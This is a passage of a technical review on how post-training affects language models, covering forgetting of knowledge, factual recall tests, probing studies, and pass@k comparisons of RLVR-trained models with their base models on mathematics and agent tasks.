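| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| **Overall** | **10.8** | **11.4** | **6.7** | **8.2** | **5.4** | **10.3** |

Llama 3.1 8B resembles the invented example. Its overall accuracy, corrected for guessing, rose only from 54.5% to 55.1%. Yet the post-trained version lost 10.8% of the questions, about a fifth of those the base model had answered correctly by this measure, and gained slightly more. QwQ-32B lost half as much and gained slightly less overall, although it gained far more on mathematics problems with written answers.

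Harmon and colleagues call forgetting below 10% low and forgetting from 10% to 20% moderate. By this standard, forgetting was usually low to moderate, and it tended to be lower in larger models. Overall forgetting fell from 8.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model to 6.7% for the 32-billion-parameter one. But in general knowledge, forgetting rose from 6.8% to 15.3% between the same two models, with a peak of 23.4% at 14 billion parameters.

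The two groups with the largest losses are poor measures of knowledge, despite their names. "Culture" has two tasks, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and recommending films. "General knowledge" includes two MMLU subjects, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The science and liberal arts groups measure factual knowledge better, because they draw on dozens of MMLU subjects such as anatomy, law and history. The three models lost 2% to 8% of the questions in these groups, and in five of the six cases they gained more than they lost.

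The prompts also differed. Base models saw solved examples, while post-trained models saw none and reasoned before answering. On MMLU, the base models did not write out their reasoning, so some of the post-trained models' gains probably came from writing out theirs. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that the new prompt may be why a model no longer produces a lost answer, and that the base model may already have been able to give a gained one.

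Training on a narrow subject caused larger losses. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, lost 28.8% of the questions and gained 4.2%. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a wider range of subjects, lost 2.9% and gained 5.3%. Some losses in specialised models were changes in answer format, as when a coding model put its answer inside a program or replied with a number when the test required a letter. Using a language model to extract the answers from the responses corrected the worst outliers but did not change the overall trends. Reinforcement learning and instruction tuning on reasoning caused similar amounts of forgetting, which suggests that the range of the training data matters more than the method.

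Lin and colleagues reduced the alignment tax by averaging the parameters of two versions, but averaging did not reliably prevent forgetting here. It slightly improved OpenThinker-7B, whose parameters had moved by only 1.8% from their starting point. For OpenThinker3-7B, whose parameters had moved by about 20%, the averaged model often repeated words without reaching an answer.

Knowledge tests can also miss other kinds of forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) tested models after further post-training on legal and medical material and found that robustness and default behaviour declined most. Instruction tuning caused more forgetting than DPO in every group of abilities, and DPO sometimes restored part of what models had lost during instruction tuning.

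Even a model's average score at predicting ordinary text, which pretraining improves most directly, can hide differences in both directions. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on about 80 million words. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 9.9 to 13.9 after post-training. But the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 specific kinds of text where the paper found a clear difference between the two models. These included several features of narrative style and some common grammatical constructions. The base model was better at source information and archival formatting. The count of 17 doesn't measure how much text each kind covers, so the chat version can do better on most of these kinds and still have a worse average.

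### A direct test of factual recall

Khalil and Mourad's *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* tests knowledge more directly, because a model has to produce the facts itself instead of choosing among options. They entered a competition in which models with up to 32 billion parameters list every correct answer to a factual query without looking anything up. The queries cover six relations, such as the area of a place or the city where a person died. If a model lists the set of answers *S*, the correct set is *G*, and *T* answers match, the score is

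2*T* / (|*S*| + |*G*|).

A model that names three of a country's four neighbours and one wrong country scores 6/8, or 0.75. Numbers count as correct if they are within 5% of the reference. For queries with no correct answer, such as the place of death of someone still alive, an empty list scores 1.

Khalil and Mourad gave the Gemma 3 27B base model an unfinished text. For areas, the text was a few complete sentences about other places, followed by "The total area of Vygozero is". They sampled 64 to 256 continuations and kept the answers that recurred. They asked the instruction-tuned version questions through its chat interface, with solved examples in the prompt, and then asked it to check each candidate answer.

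| Relation | Instruction-tuned, chat | Base, completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 | +0.203 |
| Seating capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 | +0.156 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | +0.090 |
| Stock exchange | 0.784 | 0.872 | +0.088 |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 | +0.067 |
| Land borders | 0.946 | 0.958 | +0.012 |
| **All queries** | **0.568** | **0.684** | **+0.116** |

Two of the base model's six leads are weak evidence, because there were only 10 award queries and the versions were about 1 point apart on land borders. The largest differences were on exact numbers, which a model can't easily work out from other things it knows.

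Khalil and Mourad ran the completion system on both versions of four models to see how much of the gap came from the interface. They also sampled 8 to 12 answers to each of 100 questions about area and checked whether any was right.

| Model | Base model's lead with the same completion system | Base, any sampled area right | Instruction-tuned, any sampled area right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95% | 69% |
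| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84% | 47% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.016 | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82% | 77% |

Running both versions of Gemma 3 27B on the same system reduced the gap between them from 0.116 to 0.085, so the interface and the steps around it explain only about a quarter of the difference. The completion format may still favour the base model, but the instruction-tuned version also scored higher with it, about 0.60 compared with 0.57 through chat. Another prompt might have raised the instruction-tuned version's score further.

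Of the other models, Gemma 2 27B lost nothing on the full task and Mistral Nemo lost very little, so the results don't support a general claim that instruction tuning harms recall. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the loss depends on how developers tune a model, and that four pairs are too few to say how common it is.

Training before the instruction stage may also affect how much knowledge a model loses. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) compared several mid-training methods and found that models trained with any of them lost a modest amount of factual recall and general knowledge after post-training. The model trained with Switch Distillation started post-training with slightly lower recall than the one trained with ordinary next-token prediction, but it lost the least and finished with the highest recall score.

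### Erased or unexpressed

A model can fail to give a fact because the fact is no longer in its parameters or because the prompt doesn't elicit it. Khalil and Mourad interpret the missing areas in Gemma 3's samples as forgotten facts, but 12 samples can't establish that. If a model gives the correct answer 2% of the time, 12 independent samples will all miss it about 78% of the time. Post-training often concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so a fact could remain in the model but become too rare to appear in a small sample. It is also unclear which prompt produced the 69% for Gemma 3 27B, because the result is listed under the chat interface in the paper's table but under the completion prompt in its text.

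In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) checked whether models' internal activations contain information missing from their answers. He trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and compared its results with the model's own answers. He tested each probe on statements it had not trained on, so it could not succeed by memorising the facts. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

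The table gives his results in *d*′, which measures how well scores separate true statements from false ones. Zero means the scores do no better than chance, and a negative value means false statements tend to score higher. At 2, a true statement scores higher than a false one about 92% of the time. The highest possible value here is 4.54. Each arrow runs from the base model to the final post-trained version.

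| Model | Varied facts, probe | Varied facts, answers | Negated statements, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 → 2.05 | 1.79 → 1.84 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 → 2.09 | 1.41 → 1.68 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.89 → 1.64 | 1.61 → 1.34 | 4.54 → 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.82 → 1.93 | 0.81 → 1.46 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.24 → 2.26 | 1.64 → 1.97 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.28 → 2.15 | 1.94 → 1.77 | 4.54 → 4.54 |

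On varied facts, the probe results changed little except in OLMo 3, where the probe and the answers both got worse. OLMo 3 may have lost some information, but there is little sign that post-training erased the tested facts from the other five models. The Gemma base models' answers are less reliable than the rest because these models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

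Gemma 3 12B appears in both studies. Its probe score stayed the same in Laubrock's test, while its recall of areas fell sharply in Khalil and Mourad's. Both results can be right, because the studies tested different facts and telling a true statement from a false one is easier than producing an exact number, such as the area of a lake. A model could retain enough information for the first task but not the second.

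The negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", show that a gain after post-training need not involve new knowledge. Probes perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones in all six base models, yet four of those models answered poorly before post-training and much better after it. Harmon and colleagues' method would count such improvements as backward transfer.

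Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes could usually distinguish the two, but the models' answers were often close to chance or worse, and post-training lowered their *d*′ by 0.34 on average. This shows that answers can get worse while the relevant information remains available. It isn't evidence of lost facts, because the clues are in the text and the model doesn't need to remember them.

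Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of this task. Its *d*′ on newspaper articles reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 after the same training without the examples, although the probe found about as much information as before. The same examples made its answers about chat messages worse than chance, because the clues that identify AI-written news are misleading in those messages. A small amount of training can therefore change which information a model uses.

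Probes can't settle the question alone, because they show that a classifier can extract information, not that the model uses it. Laubrock also swapped internal activations between base and post-trained versions to find where their answers diverged. From about the middle of the network onward, the difference lay mainly in how the models processed the words after the text or statement. In some models, post-training had also changed how earlier layers represented the text itself, so it didn't only alter the final step of answering.

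Fine-tuning experiments provide evidence for both explanations. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models could produce a newly learned fact in response to one form of request but not another. Changing only what the researchers call the context state could recover the missing answer, so a failed answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. The experiments used controlled training on new facts, and the results may not apply to facts learned in ordinary pretraining.

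*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that narrow training can disrupt facts a model already knows. The researchers fine-tuned a model to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, with their identifiers. Of the 43 identifiers the model knew beforehand, it began to get 24 wrong during training. It was about 90% less likely to start getting a known identifier wrong if that identifier was in the training set, so training on a fact seems to help the model retain it. But the test recorded only the model's answers, and the model might have got some of the 24 right with a different prompt.

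*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses a design that helps separate forgetting from unfamiliarity with the test. The researchers train a model on a mix of facts it knows well and facts it doesn't know, then test it on other facts it knew well before this training. The known facts in the training set teach the model the task's format, so a drop in accuracy on the facts left out is harder to blame on format.

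The evidence suggests that much of the apparent loss is knowledge the model still has but doesn't express, at least for the kinds of facts Laubrock tested. The case for erasure is stronger for the exact numbers that Gemma 3 stopped producing. Briefly fine-tuning the post-trained Gemma models on some areas would directly test whether they can recover others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt ran a similar comparison on short factual questions, and the shared fine-tuning removed most, but not all, of the base models' lead.

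## Whether the gain survives when the base model gets many attempts

Suppose a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of 50, and its post-trained version solves it in 30 out of 50. With one attempt each, the base model would usually fail and the post-trained model would usually succeed, although both can solve the problem. Researchers therefore give both versions many attempts. If the post-trained model still solves more problems, training may have added solutions that the base model lacked, but if the base model catches up, training mainly made existing solutions more likely. Most of this research covers RLVR and mathematics.

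### Measuring success over many attempts

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Testers could sample exactly *k* answers and look for a correct one, but the result would depend heavily on luck. They usually sample a larger number *n*, count the correct answers *c*, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. Suppose a model gives 10 answers to a problem, 2 of them correct, and *k* is 5. There are 56 ways to pick five wrong answers and 252 ways to pick any five, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

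A simpler method would take 2/10 as the model's success rate and calculate 1 − 0.8⁵, which is 0.67, but such estimates are too low on average. The formula above is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true value over many repetitions.

When a model gets many attempts, a problem it rarely solves can count almost as much as one it usually solves. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate from 1% to 60%, pass@1 rises by 59 points but pass@256 by 8. If training raises the rate from zero to 60%, pass@1 rises by 60 points and pass@256 by nearly 100. Pass@1 alone can't distinguish these cases, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 55-point gain on AIME could come from either.

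### Where base models overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR lets models solve new problems. In mathematics, they compared base models (Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) to versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR alone. Both versions received the same prompt, without solved examples, and answered each problem up to 1,024 times. In coding and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some post-training, so those comparisons show only the effect of adding RLVR.

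The RLVR models led when each model had one attempt, but the models they were trained from generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two RLVR models known for high AIME scores began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but they also fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

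Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
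| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, accuracy at one attempt nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Pass@256 fell less on MATH-500, and after 150 steps the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model there even at 256 attempts. Repeating the training problems may have contributed to the narrowing, since 450 steps at 128 problems per step would cover the 2,000 problems about 29 times.

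The MATH-500 scores at one attempt probably exaggerate the gain. The base model scored 34.5% here, but Xu and colleagues measured 67.3% for the same model when they tested it without a chat template. An unsuitable prompt affects pass@256 less, because the base model needs only one readable correct answer in 256 attempts.

The two versions also solved much the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a group of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues then checked how probable the RLVR model's solutions to two AIME problems were under the base model. These solutions were about as probable as the likelier of the base model's own. The team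 concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Two problems are weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning, but the overlap in solved problems also supports the conclusion.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 by training on its solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Many released models, including Olmo 3, learn from stronger models as well as from RLVR, so a limit on RLVR doesn't imply the same limit on post-training as a whole.

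### Lucky guesses

A model that keeps guessing will eventually be right, and sooner if there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The starting model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Real models' guesses are less evenly spread, but some of the base models' successes on AIME after many attempts could be luck.

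Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from guessing by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On a filtered set of AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, where the curves crossed in the same way, because a program must pass a whole set of tests.

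Checking solutions by reading them isn't foolproof, however. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of the items it lists. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gets 805 for a sum that should be 905. The errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. The solution is incorrect, though its sound method shows that the answer wasn't a blind guess.

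Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring how many problems a model solves with at least a given success rate *τ*. They call this share Cover@*τ*, written *G*(*τ*) below, and show that

pass@k = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − *τ*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> *G*(*τ*) d*τ*.

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of *G* over all success rates. The weights are equal at *k* = 1, but at *k* = 256 they are concentrated on success rates near zero, with an average *τ* of about 0.4%, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds.

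RLVR raised scores when a problem counted as solved only if the model succeeded in a larger share of its attempts. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already post-trained. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, it solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, compared with 22.7% after RLVR. It solved 1.1% in at least four fifths of its attempts, compared with 12.0% after RLVR. These results show that RLVR made success more dependable, but they do not show whether it made any new problem solvable.

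### Larger models and other tasks

The base model doesn't always catch up with the post-trained one when both get more attempts. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used RLVR to train the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on 92,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation and tables. On AIME 2024, the smaller base model caught up at 64 attempts, but the larger one didn't catch up within the range they tested.

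Size can't be the whole explanation, because one of the RLVR models that fell behind its base model on AIME in Yue and colleagues' tests also had 32 billion parameters. The training differed, and the sampling may have differed too. Cheng and colleagues' usual setting kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, while Yue and colleagues kept 95%. A stricter cut-off removes more of the unlikely tokens that lead to rare solutions. Cheng and colleagues found that loosening such settings improved their RLVR models' results over many attempts, and they advise caution in treating pass@k as the limit of what a model can do.

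The result also depended on the subject. On zebra puzzles, which ask who owns what from a list of clues, both RLVR models stayed ahead of their base models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such puzzles are rarer than mathematics in pretraining data, so the base models had less to learn from. Consistent with this explanation, a separate experiment found that scores in mathematics, coding and science rose even when RLVR used problems from other subjects, whereas scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly when the training included problems of those kinds.

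### Longer and staged training

Cheng and colleagues also cite ProRL, a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, which found that long training can produce solutions the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. The effect was greatest where the base model was weak. But longer training doesn't guarantee such gains. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, pass@256 fell as training continued.

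A model trained with GRPO can't learn from problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the model trained on those solutions. Finally, they applied RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty.

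The table compares this method with ordinary RLVR on five models. It gives the change in pass@256 relative to each starting model, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Starting model | Ordinary RLVR | Staged training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
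| **Average** | **−0.5** | **+9.8** |

The average for ordinary RLVR includes a gain of 14 points and a loss of 15, so it doesn't show that RLVR leaves coverage unchanged. Staged training raised coverage for all five models. Across all models and tests, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models never solved, but failed on about 38 that the starting models had solved.

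Two features of the experiment weaken the conclusion. Using the teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, which can widen coverage even without RLVR. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model, yet it scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 at one attempt, and Qwen3-8B scored 20.3%. Xu and colleagues measured 75.8% for the Qwen3-8B base model on the same test. The set-up, perhaps the prompt or a limit on answer length, probably hid much of what these models could do, and staged training may partly have taught them to cope with it.

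### Agents that search for information

RLVR may have more room to add abilities when an agent uses software tools, because the agent can act on what it finds. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Their hardest questions need two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who the director is.

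On 100 such questions, the model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning and 81 afterward. With a single attempt, its success rate fell from 36.3% to 33.5% after training. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues interpret it as an expansion of what the agent can do.

The effect of reinforcement learning is too small to be sure of. After training, the model solved five questions it had missed before and no longer solved one. If each of those six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The contrast with instruction tuning is clearer. A third version, tuned on expert answers to the same 200 training questions, solved only 73. The reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that this version missed, while the reverse happened only once. The tuned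 version also tried only about 15 different sequences of searches per question on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

### Sampling likelier solutions without training

If RLVR only makes a base model's likely solutions even more likely, a better sampling method might achieve the same result without training. In 2025, Karan and Du proposed *power sampling*, which raises the probability of each complete solution to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if a model's three possible solutions have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, raising them to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 94%, 6% and 0.1%.

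No one can list every possible solution to a real problem, so the method uses an approximation. It has the model repeatedly rewrite parts of its answer, and uses the probabilities of the old and new versions to choose which to keep. Karan and Du reported that its results on MATH-500 were close to those of RLVR.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on harder problems. They trained base models with RLVR, without instruction tuning, and limited every answer to 8,192 tokens. The table gives accuracy at one attempt. "Most likely token" means the base model always output its top-ranked token instead of sampling.

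| Test | Base model | Ordinary sampling | Most likely token | Power sampling | RLVR version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
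| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR. On AIME it helped in only one of four cases, and in that case it did about as well as always choosing the most likely token. It also made the model more likely to repeat itself or stop without an answer, and the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A higher length limit might have helped, but under these conditions, making the base model's likely solutions likelier did not reproduce the full gain from RLVR.

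### Borrowing the trained model's words

Zhang and colleagues looked at individual tokens, using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 with 16 attempts at each. RLVR raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model wrote answers twice as long as the base model's, used "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer instead of 0.3, and nearly always began "Alright, I have this problem".

Their main experiment lets the base model write while the RLVR model watches. At each step, both models rank the possible next tokens. If they agree on the top-ranked token, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they disagree, the RLVR model's top choice goes into the text, and both models continue from there. The RLVR model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%. The share of the RLVR gain that this recovers is

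(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5%,

with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain in three pairs of models.

The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four percent amounts to roughly 250 tokens from the RLVR model in each answer. The procedure also used the RLVR model at every step to determine where to intervene. Each token it supplied then influenced everything the base model generated afterward.

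Zhang and colleagues tried simpler changes to see which of these choices mattered.

| What the base model did | Accuracy | Share of RLVR gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote normally | 10.0% | 0% |
| Began with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Began with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
| Began with "Alright" and used its own top token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Used the RLVR model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% | 91% |
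| Wrote "Wait" at points set by a fixed rule | 4.5% | Below base |

Starting the base model's answer with the single word "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. This estimate is rough, because the base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% in different runs, and adding "I" to the opening halved the benefit. Since "Alright" contains no mathematics, it presumably leads the base model towards a more careful style of solution learned in pretraining.

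The later choices mattered more. With the same opening word, they added another 5.2 points, while the base model's top choices at the same places added less than a third of that. No simple rule reproduced the benefit. Forcing the model to write "Wait" at set points more than halved its accuracy, even though the RLVR model often writes "Wait". In a sample of successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pausing words. RLVR seems to have improved many small decisions that depend on the state of the solution, such as whether a total needs checking.

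In a separate run with up to 512 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues measured pass@k for all three ways of writing.

| Model | Method | 1 attempt | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| | RLVR | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| | Base with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
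| Qwen3-8B | Base | 19.8% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| | RLVR | 28.3% | 42.6% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |
| | Base with borrowed tokens | 27.2% | 40.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 64.2% | 72.5% |

The RLVR models kept a clear lead up to 64 attempts and lost it by 256. A study's conclusion can therefore depend on how many attempts it allows. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied RLVR directly to checkpoints of small base models and found that it raised grade-school mathematics scores at both 1 and 32 attempts. They say this expands what the models can do. When instruction tuning came first, RLVR raised the score at 1 attempt but slightly lowered it at 32. The order of training may therefore matter, but a test that stops at 32 attempts can't rule out that the base models would overtake the RLVR models with more.

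Borrowing tokens gave the highest pass@256 for both models. For Qwen3-4B, its lead over the RLVR model was 6.1 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 11.0, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The base model begins its answers in many different ways, and borrowing keeps more of that variety than RLVR does. West and Potts found that post-training also reduced variety in random choices and creative writing. The combined result suggests that some of the better decisions can be kept without losing as much variety. It doesn't prove that RLVR created new solutions, because the answers came from a mixture of two models.

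### Elicitation, new ability and reliability

Much of the RLVR gain in mathematics looks like elicitation. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 grade-school problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token but got right after RLVR. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. In another small model, they reproduced about 80% of the gain by strengthening a few internal features, most of which concerned layout, such as breaks between steps. Much of that gain came from putting the answer where the grader looked for it. Training for 2,000 further steps also improved the answers themselves, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

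Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of RLVR depends on what the base model can already do. If the base model sometimes produces complete solutions, RLVR can make them more frequent, as in most of the mathematics results. A model may instead know each step but almost never combine the steps correctly. For this case, Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models had learned two functions separately, and reinforcement learning taught them the new ability to apply one to the output of the other. If the model lacks the steps, it needs other training first.

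In Qu's own experiments, which used three small models on artificial tasks, a model that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve if it never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps made large gains from reinforcement learning possible. Such practice is also the most plausible reason the teacher's solutions helped in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

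High coverage helps someone using a model only if they can identify the right answer. A programmer with good tests can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes. A person asking a mathematics question usually can't check 256 answers, and the most common one may be wrong. On Zhang and colleagues' AIME problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Qwen3-4B base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 16.7%, still below the RLVR model's 19.3% with a single answer.

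Even with a perfect checker, the base model needed about four attempts to match one from the RLVR model. The base model's answers were half as long, so four of them took about twice as much text as one RLVR answer. RLVR therefore reduced the text needed to get the same result and made the model more dependable on a single attempt, but its advantage had disappeared by 256 attempts.
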